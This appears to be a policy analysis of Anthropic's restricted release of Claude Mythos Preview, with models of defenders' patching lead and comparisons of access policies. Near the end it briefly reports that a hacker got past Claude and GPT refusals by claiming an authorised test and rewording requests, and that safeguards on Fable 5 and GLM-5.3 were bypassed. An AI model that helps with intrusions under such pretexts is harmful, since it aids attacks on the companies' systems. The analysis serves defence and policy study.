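**Some break-ins have not come to light.** Espionage groups try to stay hidden, and Symantec did not describe Buckeye's use of stolen NSA tools until about three years after that use began. An attacker who runs a model privately also leaves no record with the model's developer. If this explanation is right, investigators will trace many newly discovered break-ins back to the autumn of 2026 over the next year or two. If they find few, there were probably few break-ins.

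**Defenders may have fixed the most useful flaws in time.** The strongest evidence for this is Mozilla's 271 repairs in one version of Firefox. But PHP and GitLab still had critical flaws six months after Project Glasswing began. Attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws in VulnCheck's count, but early repairs may not be the reason. Attackers used a similarly small share of the flaws in Microsoft's releases, so they may ignore most flaws anyway.

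Researchers could test this more directly by running software from before April on decoy servers and watching whether attackers use the flaws that Glasswing's members had fixed by August. Frequent attacks would mean that the fixes were protecting everyone who had installed them. Some of those attackers would have learned about the flaws from the fixes themselves, so the researchers would also need to compare flaws whose fixes were easy to spot with those whose fixes were not.

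## How much useful time remains when the delays are combined

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, 143 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched about 18% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, and many machines had not yet installed those patches. Combining the two delays suggests that about 6% of the flaws, averaged across the machines that had them, were fixed by then. Products such as Firefox did far better because their makers repair flaws quickly and update most users automatically. Restriction still probably protected more open-source software than immediate public release would have, unless wider access would have made repairs several times faster.

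### When a fix arrives in time

Let T be the defenders' lead in days. Attackers need only one way to get a comparable capability, so T is the time until the first of three events: the model leaks, someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, or attackers can freely use a rival's closed model.

T = min(T_leak, T_open, T_rival)

Let D be the day a defender finds a flaw, and F the number of days from then until a particular machine has the fix. That machine is protected in time if:

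D + F < T

Many flaws get no fix at all during the period. If q is the share that do, then:

protected share = q × P(D + F < T)

The probability P covers only flaws that get a fix. The result is a share of flaw-and-machine pairs, so one flaw on 1,000 machines counts as 1,000 pairs.

The 143-day estimate holds only if no other route was faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites British government tests in which GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. If attackers could reliably bypass OpenAI's safeguards, T was close to 16 days for those skills, and hardly any fixes came in time.

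Even an unlikely leak shortens defenders' expected lead. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that each route by which attackers could get the capability has a constant chance of opening on any given day, so the rates can be added. Suppose an open-weight model takes five months on average to match the restricted one, and a serious leak takes 20 months on average. The average wait for whichever comes first is 1 / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4 months, one month less than if there were no risk of a leak.

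### A worked example

Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 14, and it takes 60 days to report it, write the patch and release it. The fix comes out on day 74, which leaves 69 days until T = 143. Suppose also that in every 30-day period, half of the machines still without the fix install it. The share of machines with the fix t days after its release is then 1 − 2^(−t/30), so about 80% have it by day 143. If the defender finds the flaw on day 60 instead, the fix comes out on day 120 and only about 41% of machines have it by day 143.

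The 30-day figure is only an illustration. The table repeats the example using two measured medians, Verizon's 43 days for exploited flaws and Moody's 107 days for flaws with no known exploitation. The Moody's median fits Glasswing better.

| Half of the remaining machines update every | Fix released on day 74 | Fix released on day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (illustrative) | 80% | 41% |
| 43 days (Verizon) | 67% | 31% |
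| 107 days (Moody's) | 36% | 14% |

Even the last row may be too optimistic, because the formula implies that almost every machine gets the fix eventually. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38% the year before.

These percentages apply only to flaws that have a fix. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If unpatched flaws are counted too, the 80% in the first row becomes about 5% of all flaw-and-machine pairs. By early September, shortly after GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched about 18% (421 of roughly 2,300). With the 107-day figure and a fix on day 74, the share of all pairs is then 0.18 × 36%, or about 6.5%.

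The result is very different for a browser. If its maker releases a fix on day 30 and half of the remaining users update each week, practically everyone has the fix by day 143.

### Which delay matters most

A single release date hides one effect of a longer lead, which is that maintainers have time to write more patches. The calculation can include this by assuming that c fixes come out each day for R reported flaws, and that half of the remaining machines install each fix every h days:

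protected share = (c / R) × [T − (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))]

The second term in the square brackets subtracts the protection lost because machines install fixes late. Maintainers released about three fixes a day for the flaws Anthropic reported. With c = 3, R = 2,300, h = 107 and T = 143, the protected share is again 6.5%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Protected share |
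|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% |
| Lead (T) | 4 months | 4.9% |
| Lead (T) | 7 months | 12.7% |
| Lead (T) | 12 months | 29.4% |
| Repairs (c) | 6 a day | 13.0% |
| Repairs (c) | 12 a day | 26.0% |
| Installation (h) | Half every 43 days | 11.4% |
| Installation (h) | Half every 7 days | 17.3% |

The protected share depends most on the length of the lead. Doubling the lead to 286 days would roughly triple the share, to 20%, because maintainers would write twice as many fixes and users would have longer to install each one. Doubling the repair rate would double the share, and doubling the speed of installation would raise it to 10%.

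Defenders cannot choose the length of the lead, and with AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, the protected share would be only about 5% to 13%. Defenders have more influence over repairs and installation, and improvements in the two multiply. With 12 repairs a day and half of the remaining machines updating every 43 days, the protected share would reach about 45% within the same 143 days.

Faster installation alone cannot help these projects much. Even if every machine installed every fix immediately, the share would be less than 19%, because most of the flaws would still have no fix. For companies that repair nearly everything they find, installation is the main limit.

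In the same calculation, maintainers have released fixes for nearly 19% of the flaws by day 143, but machines have installed them in only 6.5% of the pairs of flaw and machine. In another 12% of pairs, almost twice as many, the fix is public but the machine does not have it, so attackers can study the fix to target that machine.

### How rediscovery changes the value of a fix

An installed fix prevents an attack only if attackers would otherwise have used that flaw. If attackers rediscovered flaws at the rate human researchers do, they would find few of them during the 143 days. Once they have a similar model, they are likely to find more, so it will matter more whether each fix is already installed.

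Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, attackers find a of them and defenders find d. If both search at random, the number that attackers alone know about is:

a × (N − d) / N

If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, attackers have 90 zero-days. That number rises to 250 if each side finds 500, then falls to 90 if each side finds 900. Better tools therefore help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and help defenders later, when few flaws are left for attackers to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, as they may well do if they use similar AI models.

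The formula treats a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it. In Glasswing, however, defenders find flaws much faster than they fix them. If both sides find 900 of the 1,000 flaws but defenders have fixed only 6.5% of theirs on a typical machine, attackers can use about 847 flaws against that machine, rather than the 90 the formula gives. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a related objection, that the favourable result depends on companies investing in defence.

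### Restricted release compared with public release

The protected share under restriction is not yet the benefit of restriction. Some machines would also have been protected if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, and more defenders would then have been able to use it. The benefit is the difference:

benefit = protected share under restriction − protected share under public release

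Attackers who have the model still need time to find and exploit each flaw. Let S be the number of days this takes for a particular flaw. A fix is in time if D + F < T + S under restriction, or if D + F < S under a public release with no effective safeguards, because attackers then have the model on day 0. The condition D + F < T is too pessimistic because it leaves out S, and it would give a protected share of zero under such a release.

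Nobody has measured S, so the table shows results for three values. The other inputs stay fixed at 143 days, three repairs a day, and half of the remaining machines updating every 107 days. The last column shows how much faster repairs would have to be under public release to protect as much as restriction does.

| Attackers need (S) | Restricted release | Public release, same repair rate | Speed-up needed to match |
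|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 11.7% | 1.3% | 8.8 times |
| 180 days | 24.5% | 9.6% | 2.5 times |
| 365 days | 46.9% | 29.4% | 1.6 times |

The case for restriction depends heavily on how fast attackers can search for flaws. Public release would have to speed up repairs almost ninefold if attackers find flaws quickly, but only by 60% if they take a year.

The effect of wider access also depends on whose software needs repair. Volunteer maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and giving the model to more people would mostly have brought them more reports, so a ninefold increase in repairs seems very unlikely there. Companies repairing their own code might have made many more repairs with wider access to a stronger model, since customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which used a weaker one, were patching about 100 flaws a day.

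*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence of what access did for companies. It compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, Glasswing firms published about 120% more flaws after they got access. The average number of flaws credited to a firm's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. The speed at which Glasswing firms fixed flaws reported by an outside programme did not change.

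Published flaws increased by only about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms. Most of that difference probably comes from the dates, since Mosk ended this comparison in May, before some of those firms could have joined. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also modest at first, at about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%. Mosk interprets this as a sign that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share could have fallen just because the firms published more flaws, even if no fix prevented an attack. The result is therefore weak evidence that early access reduced attacks, though it is good evidence that the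 extra disclosures did not cause a wave of them.

Mosk also could not see whether users installed the fixes. The study compares firms with and without access during a restricted release, but a public release would have given the model to both groups and to attackers.

Companies outside Glasswing may gain less from restriction. If such a company first gets a comparable model when someone publishes an open-weight one, attackers get it on the same day. Restriction then delays both equally and gives the company no head start, although the company can use the extra months to prepare in other ways. Some of these companies did get indirect help. Mosk found that independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code before the launch reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' software afterwards.

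Commey shows that restricting a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders excluded from access whenever the attackers get a substitute sooner, for example by stealing a model or buying access through an intermediary. Small hospitals and volunteer projects are unlikely to do either.

### Formal models of disclosure and release

The economics paper *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) examined a similar problem, how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker writes a patch. The length of this period affects how quickly the maker works and how good the patch is. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to repair the flaw while still pressing it to act.

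In a restricted release, nobody sets such a deadline. Z.ai decided when the first Glasswing members' lead ended, and in April those members could not know when that would be. An unknown date puts less pressure on a software maker than a fixed one. Anthropic can still set deadlines for individual flaws, but it cannot promise that attackers won't have the model before those deadlines pass.

A later paper, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds an attacker who chooses whether to search for zero-days and users who choose whether to install updates. Disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only if searching takes the attacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update may reveal a flaw the attacker would never have found. Capable open-weight models reduce the effort of searching, which strengthens the case for releasing updates even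 though some users install them late.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the release of an AI model. In its game, each side can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which users install over nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and build an exploit or work backwards from the patch. The developer decides how long the defender has the new model before the attacker gets it.

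When both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender while the attacker still had Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. The best head start in the main calculation was 24 weeks.

That number is less certain than the general result. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts to estimate how often each step would succeed. They also chose a penalty for delay within the range where a temporary head start was the best policy, and a different penalty would change the length of the head start. Most importantly, the attacker in their game cannot get a comparable model from anyone else. In reality, GLM-5.3 arrived 25 days before the 168 days were over. The game also has only one defender, so it leaves out defenders who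 don't get access under a restricted release.

Commey includes both rival sources and excluded defenders. The probability that a chosen defender deploys protection before attackers find a substitute and before a planned public release is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers get a substitute, and τ is the time until the planned release. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a planned one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine.

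The formula also shows that uncertainty about when the lead will end lowers defenders' chance of success. Suppose deployment takes 250 days on average and there is no planned public release. Defenders would succeed 44% of the time if attackers always took exactly 143 days, but only 36% of the time if attackers averaged 143 days and their time varied as Commey assumes. The chance is lower because shortening the lead hurts defenders more than lengthening it by the same amount helps them.

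Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a temporary head start for defenders in 31.3%, continued restriction in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Several of the most important inputs, including the time sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute, have never been measured.

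### What the combined estimate leaves out

The 6.5% figure weights every flaw and every machine equally. Maintainers repaired serious flaws first, so the share of potential harm prevented could be higher. But the figure also counts a machine as protected even if attackers used the published fix to attack it before its owner installed the update.

The estimate also assumes that the delays are independent, but finding more flaws lengthens the queue for repair, and a leak would be worse if it happened while that queue was long. It uses a single T, although attackers gain different skills at different times, as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. It leaves out flaws in new code and the later steps of an attack, where much of the harm may be prevented whether or not a fix exists.

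The repair data leave out the flaws that Glasswing's members found in their own software, so the protected share across the whole programme could be much higher than 6.5%.

### A new lead with each model

If open-weight models stay the same number of months behind, each new restricted model starts another lead. These leads overlap when developers release a new model before others catch up with the previous one.

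| Restricted model | Release (2026) | Open-weight match | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | GLM-5.3, 28 August | 143 days |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 148 days |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | March to June 2027, if the lag stays at 4 to 7 months | Not yet known |

The first two leads overlapped for 80 days, so together they covered 211 days rather than their sum of 291. The dates are only approximate because the two matches are for different skills.

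The second lead gave defenders extra time only for flaws that Mythos 5 could find and Mythos Preview could not. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in April became easier for attackers to find in late August, even if defenders had a newer model by then. The same maintainers also have to fix the flaws found during both leads. If they are still working through the reports from one model when the next arrives, the second lead produces more findings but not many more fixes.

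A head start is worth more when the new model is much better than the last. Landolt and colleagues calculated the best head start for four successive releases, this time with only one flaw in the game. For the move from GPT-4o to o4-mini, the best head start was 25 weeks, which prevented 41% of attacks. For the smaller step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it was 11 weeks, which prevented 14%. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers what happens when models approach the highest performance possible in a field. The leader then has little or no advantage, and safety depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. In hacking, that would mean a new restricted model finds few flaws that attackers' models cannot, so defenders would have to rely on repairing known flaws faster.

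## What restriction costs and what could replace it

A restricted release keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers. Independent researchers, small firms and foreign governments wait for a tool that large American companies already have, outsiders cannot fully check the developer's claims, and the public cannot use the model for other work. Nobody has estimated the monetary value of these losses, or of the attacks that early repairs prevented. Any judgment about whether withholding Claude Mythos Preview was worthwhile therefore relies largely on guesses about rare but very expensive attacks. It is easier to argue for widening access before attackers catch up, and for paying for more repairs in the meantime.

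### Defenders without the tool

Project Glasswing's first members were mostly large companies. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier and Lie (2026) called this sensible because these companies make the most widely used software and the model probably works best on code like theirs. Industrial controllers, medical devices and regional banks' systems run more unusual code, in which the model is less likely to find flaws without expert help. An attacker who knows such a system could provide that help. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted specialists in these fields to have access too.

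Glasswing's June expansion into power, water and healthcare partly answered this objection. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme from April. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) only began offering Mythos models to independent researchers on 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. These researchers had to show government identification and could get only the lowest of three access levels, even though attackers could already download a comparable model without anyone's approval.

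Excluded defenders had other tools. In April OpenAI began expanding its vetted programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members could soon use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model writes a working exploit for a published flaw so that a defender can test a repair. Excluded defenders in OpenAI's programme mainly missed out on Mythos Preview's advantage at building exploits, while those in neither programme missed out on more.

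Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned an initiative called Open Source Shield to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

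Critics reply that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. Z.ai seems to have partly agreed, since it planned to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Anthropic's tests suggest that this limit had little effect once the weights were public.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In April Anthropic reported how often contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model flagged sound code. Schneier objected in an essay that without the second figure nobody could tell whether the published successes were typical. The essay called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, none of which requires a general release.

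Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days, and its dashboard has since shown how many of the reviewed findings were real. But the reviewed findings are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones, and most of the less serious ones have not been reviewed.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier was still dissatisfied in June because almost none of the flaws had patches and Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISLE's discoveries give that claim some support, but in CAISI's tests Mythos Preview was clearly better than other models at building exploits. Outside tests like these are more informative than Anthropic's examples or its critics' doubts.

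### Control by a few companies

Anthropic decided which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Schneier objects that if the company overlooks a flaw in a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say in that choice. The decision also affects competition. Axios noted that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

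The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that the restrictions set a worrying precedent, because less well-meaning companies could use similar ones to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. Its example is Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. At launch, if a request looked like distillation, Anthropic sent it to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and began notifying users two days later.

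Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects. The critics mainly oppose a company deciding alone, or restriction becoming the normal way to release models. They object less to the original decision. Schneier called withholding the model "evidence of seriousness", and the Stimson Center conceded that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction from the first day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

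### Lost uses and false confidence

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the best programming scores of its time, but the public had no version of it for 63 days, until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Fable 5 restored most of the lost uses, but its safeguards still block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters deliberately block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A new filter in late June then blocked more routine coding and debugging requests, but the announcement gives no rate.

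Restriction could also make people feel safer than they are. The Stimson Center argues that restriction draws money and attention away from repairs. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, but doesn't show that restriction contributed to the proposed cut. Large software companies seem to have put more effort into repairs, since they reported fixing far more flaws after Glasswing began.

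There is better evidence against trusting safeguards too much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request. Uren concludes that legitimate and criminal hacking look the same unless one knows the user's intent. That is a reason to check who the user is, as vetted programmes do, instead of relying only on filters.

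### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using them. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest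 AI models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. Without its text, outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts.

Access returned in stages:

- 26 June: Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, as reported by Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Quartz (2026) put the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.
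- 30 June: Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available worldwide again. Anthropic was still arranging Mythos 5 access for its international partners.

All the partners in the first stage were American, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House. After weeks of negotiation, the European Union received an offer of access in early June and lost it days later. Chatham House argues that cutting off allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis.

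Mythos 5 was 148 days ahead of the first comparable open-weight model. American defenders had no access to it for at least 14 of those days, almost a tenth, and foreign defenders went without it for longer. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, some early members could still use the older Mythos Preview, so the interruption did them less harm.

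Anthropic's restriction made it easier for the government to impose its own. The company had already described the model's abilities as dangerous, drawn up a list of approved users and kept the model on servers where the company could switch it off. The government only had to take over deciding who was on the list. It could not have done this if the model's weights had been public.

The government still had influence after the order ended. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and the Commerce Department can bring back the restrictions, according to DW. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed applications for Anthropic's highest level of access.

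Schneier had argued that one company should not make such decisions, and an elected government has a stronger claim to make them. But an unpublished order that the government reversed within three weeks is a poor way to make them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It also argues that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

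### Whether a few months are worth having

Uren considers the dispute moot. In late June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren concluded from this that nobody could keep such abilities from attackers any longer, and that governments should focus on securing their systems. The Stimson Center likewise expected an open version of Mythos within a year.

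The open version came much sooner than that, but a temporary advantage can still be useful. Mozilla, for example, finished its large batch of Firefox repairs months before GLM-5.3 appeared. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in vetted access. Uren's evidence mainly shows that criminals could do ordinary hacking without the best models, and it doesn't show that they already had Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits.

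The argument against restriction is much stronger once attackers have caught up. Since 28 August, withholding Mythos Preview's ability to build browser exploits has protected very little, because anyone with enough computing power can get that ability from GLM-5.3. A developer could therefore announce from the start that it will widen access by the time a comparable open-weight model appears.

### When restriction is worthwhile

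Restriction is worthwhile if:

A > E + U

A is the expected harm avoided because defenders with access fix flaws earlier. E is the expected harm caused because excluded defenders fix flaws later than they would have with the model. U is the value of the other uses people lose.

| Quantity | What is known | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead (affects A) | 143 to 211 days for Mythos Preview | Measured |
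| Fixes installed in time (affects A) | About 6% for open-source flaws | Estimated from measured delays |
| Attacks those fixes prevented (affects A) | No direct observations | Guess |
| Damage per attack (affects A and E) | Up to $10 billion in a past case, NotPetya | Guess for future attacks |
| Repairs that excluded defenders would have made (E) | Businesses using a weaker model patched about 100 flaws a day | Guess |
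| Lost use (U) | No public version for 63 days | Duration measured, value guessed |

Suppose restriction gets 3,000 extra flaws fixed before attackers can use them, and attackers would otherwise have used 0.5% of them, close to the share VulnCheck found for flaws credited to Anthropic. Restriction would then prevent attacks through 15 flaws. If the attacks through each flaw would have caused $10 million in damage, A is $150 million. If E and U total $400 million, restriction is not worthwhile.

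Suppose the fixes also make one attack on the scale of NotPetya five percentage points less likely. If such an attack costs $10 billion, that adds $500 million to A, and restriction is clearly worthwhile. No data from 2026 can confirm or rule out a difference of that size.

The condition leaves out attacks that restriction prevents during the lead simply by keeping the model from attackers, whether or not anyone repairs anything. Counting these would strengthen the case for restriction. The condition also leaves out attacks that people build from published fixes, which would weaken the case.

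### Other ways to release a model

| Policy | Who gets access | When | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release with safeguards (Fable 5) | Everyone, but a weaker model answers hacking requests | 63 days after Mythos Preview | No known universal jailbreak by 30 June, but some harmless requests blocked |
| OpenAI's vetted access | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Expanded in April 2026 | NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month |
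| Anthropic's three tiers | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all three | Since October 2026 | Lowest tier blocked 46 of 50 tasks in one test |
| Scanning without access to the model | Business customers, for their own code | Since August 2026 | Customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an earlier, weaker model |
| Delayed open weights (GLM-5.3) | Selected partners first, then everyone | After two weeks | Simple methods got past the safeguards |

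The NATO figure, from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, shows heavy use but not how many flaws anyone fixed.

Anthropic's tiers give more freedom to users who pass stricter checks. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming flaws, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks and exploit building, for up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers testing systems such as power grids. The 50-task test used Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Hacker News. The safeguards blocked every task at the first request without special access but blocked none with Red Team Access, which let the model complete 34. An independent researcher in the lowest tier therefore still gets much less help than a large company's testers.

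Scanning reaches more defenders with less added risk. Anthropic reasons that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer the model directly, which scanning customers cannot do. It is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. OpenAI started a similar programme with GPT-5.5 in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Many small organisations have nobody who could use a hacking model well, so a list of flaws with suggested patches may help them more than access to the model would. If Anthropic had offered scanning in April, it could have lowered E considerably without giving attackers the model.

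Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that Z.ai was the first Chinese developer Wagner knew of to publicly delay releasing a model's weights on safety grounds. Two weeks is long enough for a browser that updates weekly to ship some repairs, but far too short for open-source software. At the repair and installation rates behind the 6% estimate, a 14-day lead would protect less than 0.1% of flaw-and-machine pairs.

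In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow AI development, whereas a restricted release delays outsiders' access to a finished model. The wait could give defenders more time between models, but only if the companies behind open-weight models waited too. Otherwise those companies might catch up sooner.

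### Paying for repairs

A developer can also help defenders fix more in the same lead time by paying for repairs. So far, most of the money has gone into model credits. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic promised up to 25 times as much in credits as it donated in cash. In August it added $35 million in credits for patching widely used projects, automating repairs and trying designs that prevent whole classes of attack. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for essential services, covering subsidised model access, training and technical support.

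Credits do not pay for the people who check and approve patches. Increasing repairs from three a day to twelve would quadruple the protected share. If each additional worker completes one repair a week and costs $200,000 a year, the nine extra repairs a day would require roughly 63 people and cost about $5 million over the period. If each repair took a worker a month, the project would need about 270 people and $21 million, still less than the $35 million in credits.

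A newcomer may need months to learn a project's code, so the quickest gains would probably come from paying volunteers who already know the code to work on it full time. Because hiring is slow, a developer would also have to start funding this work before releasing the model.
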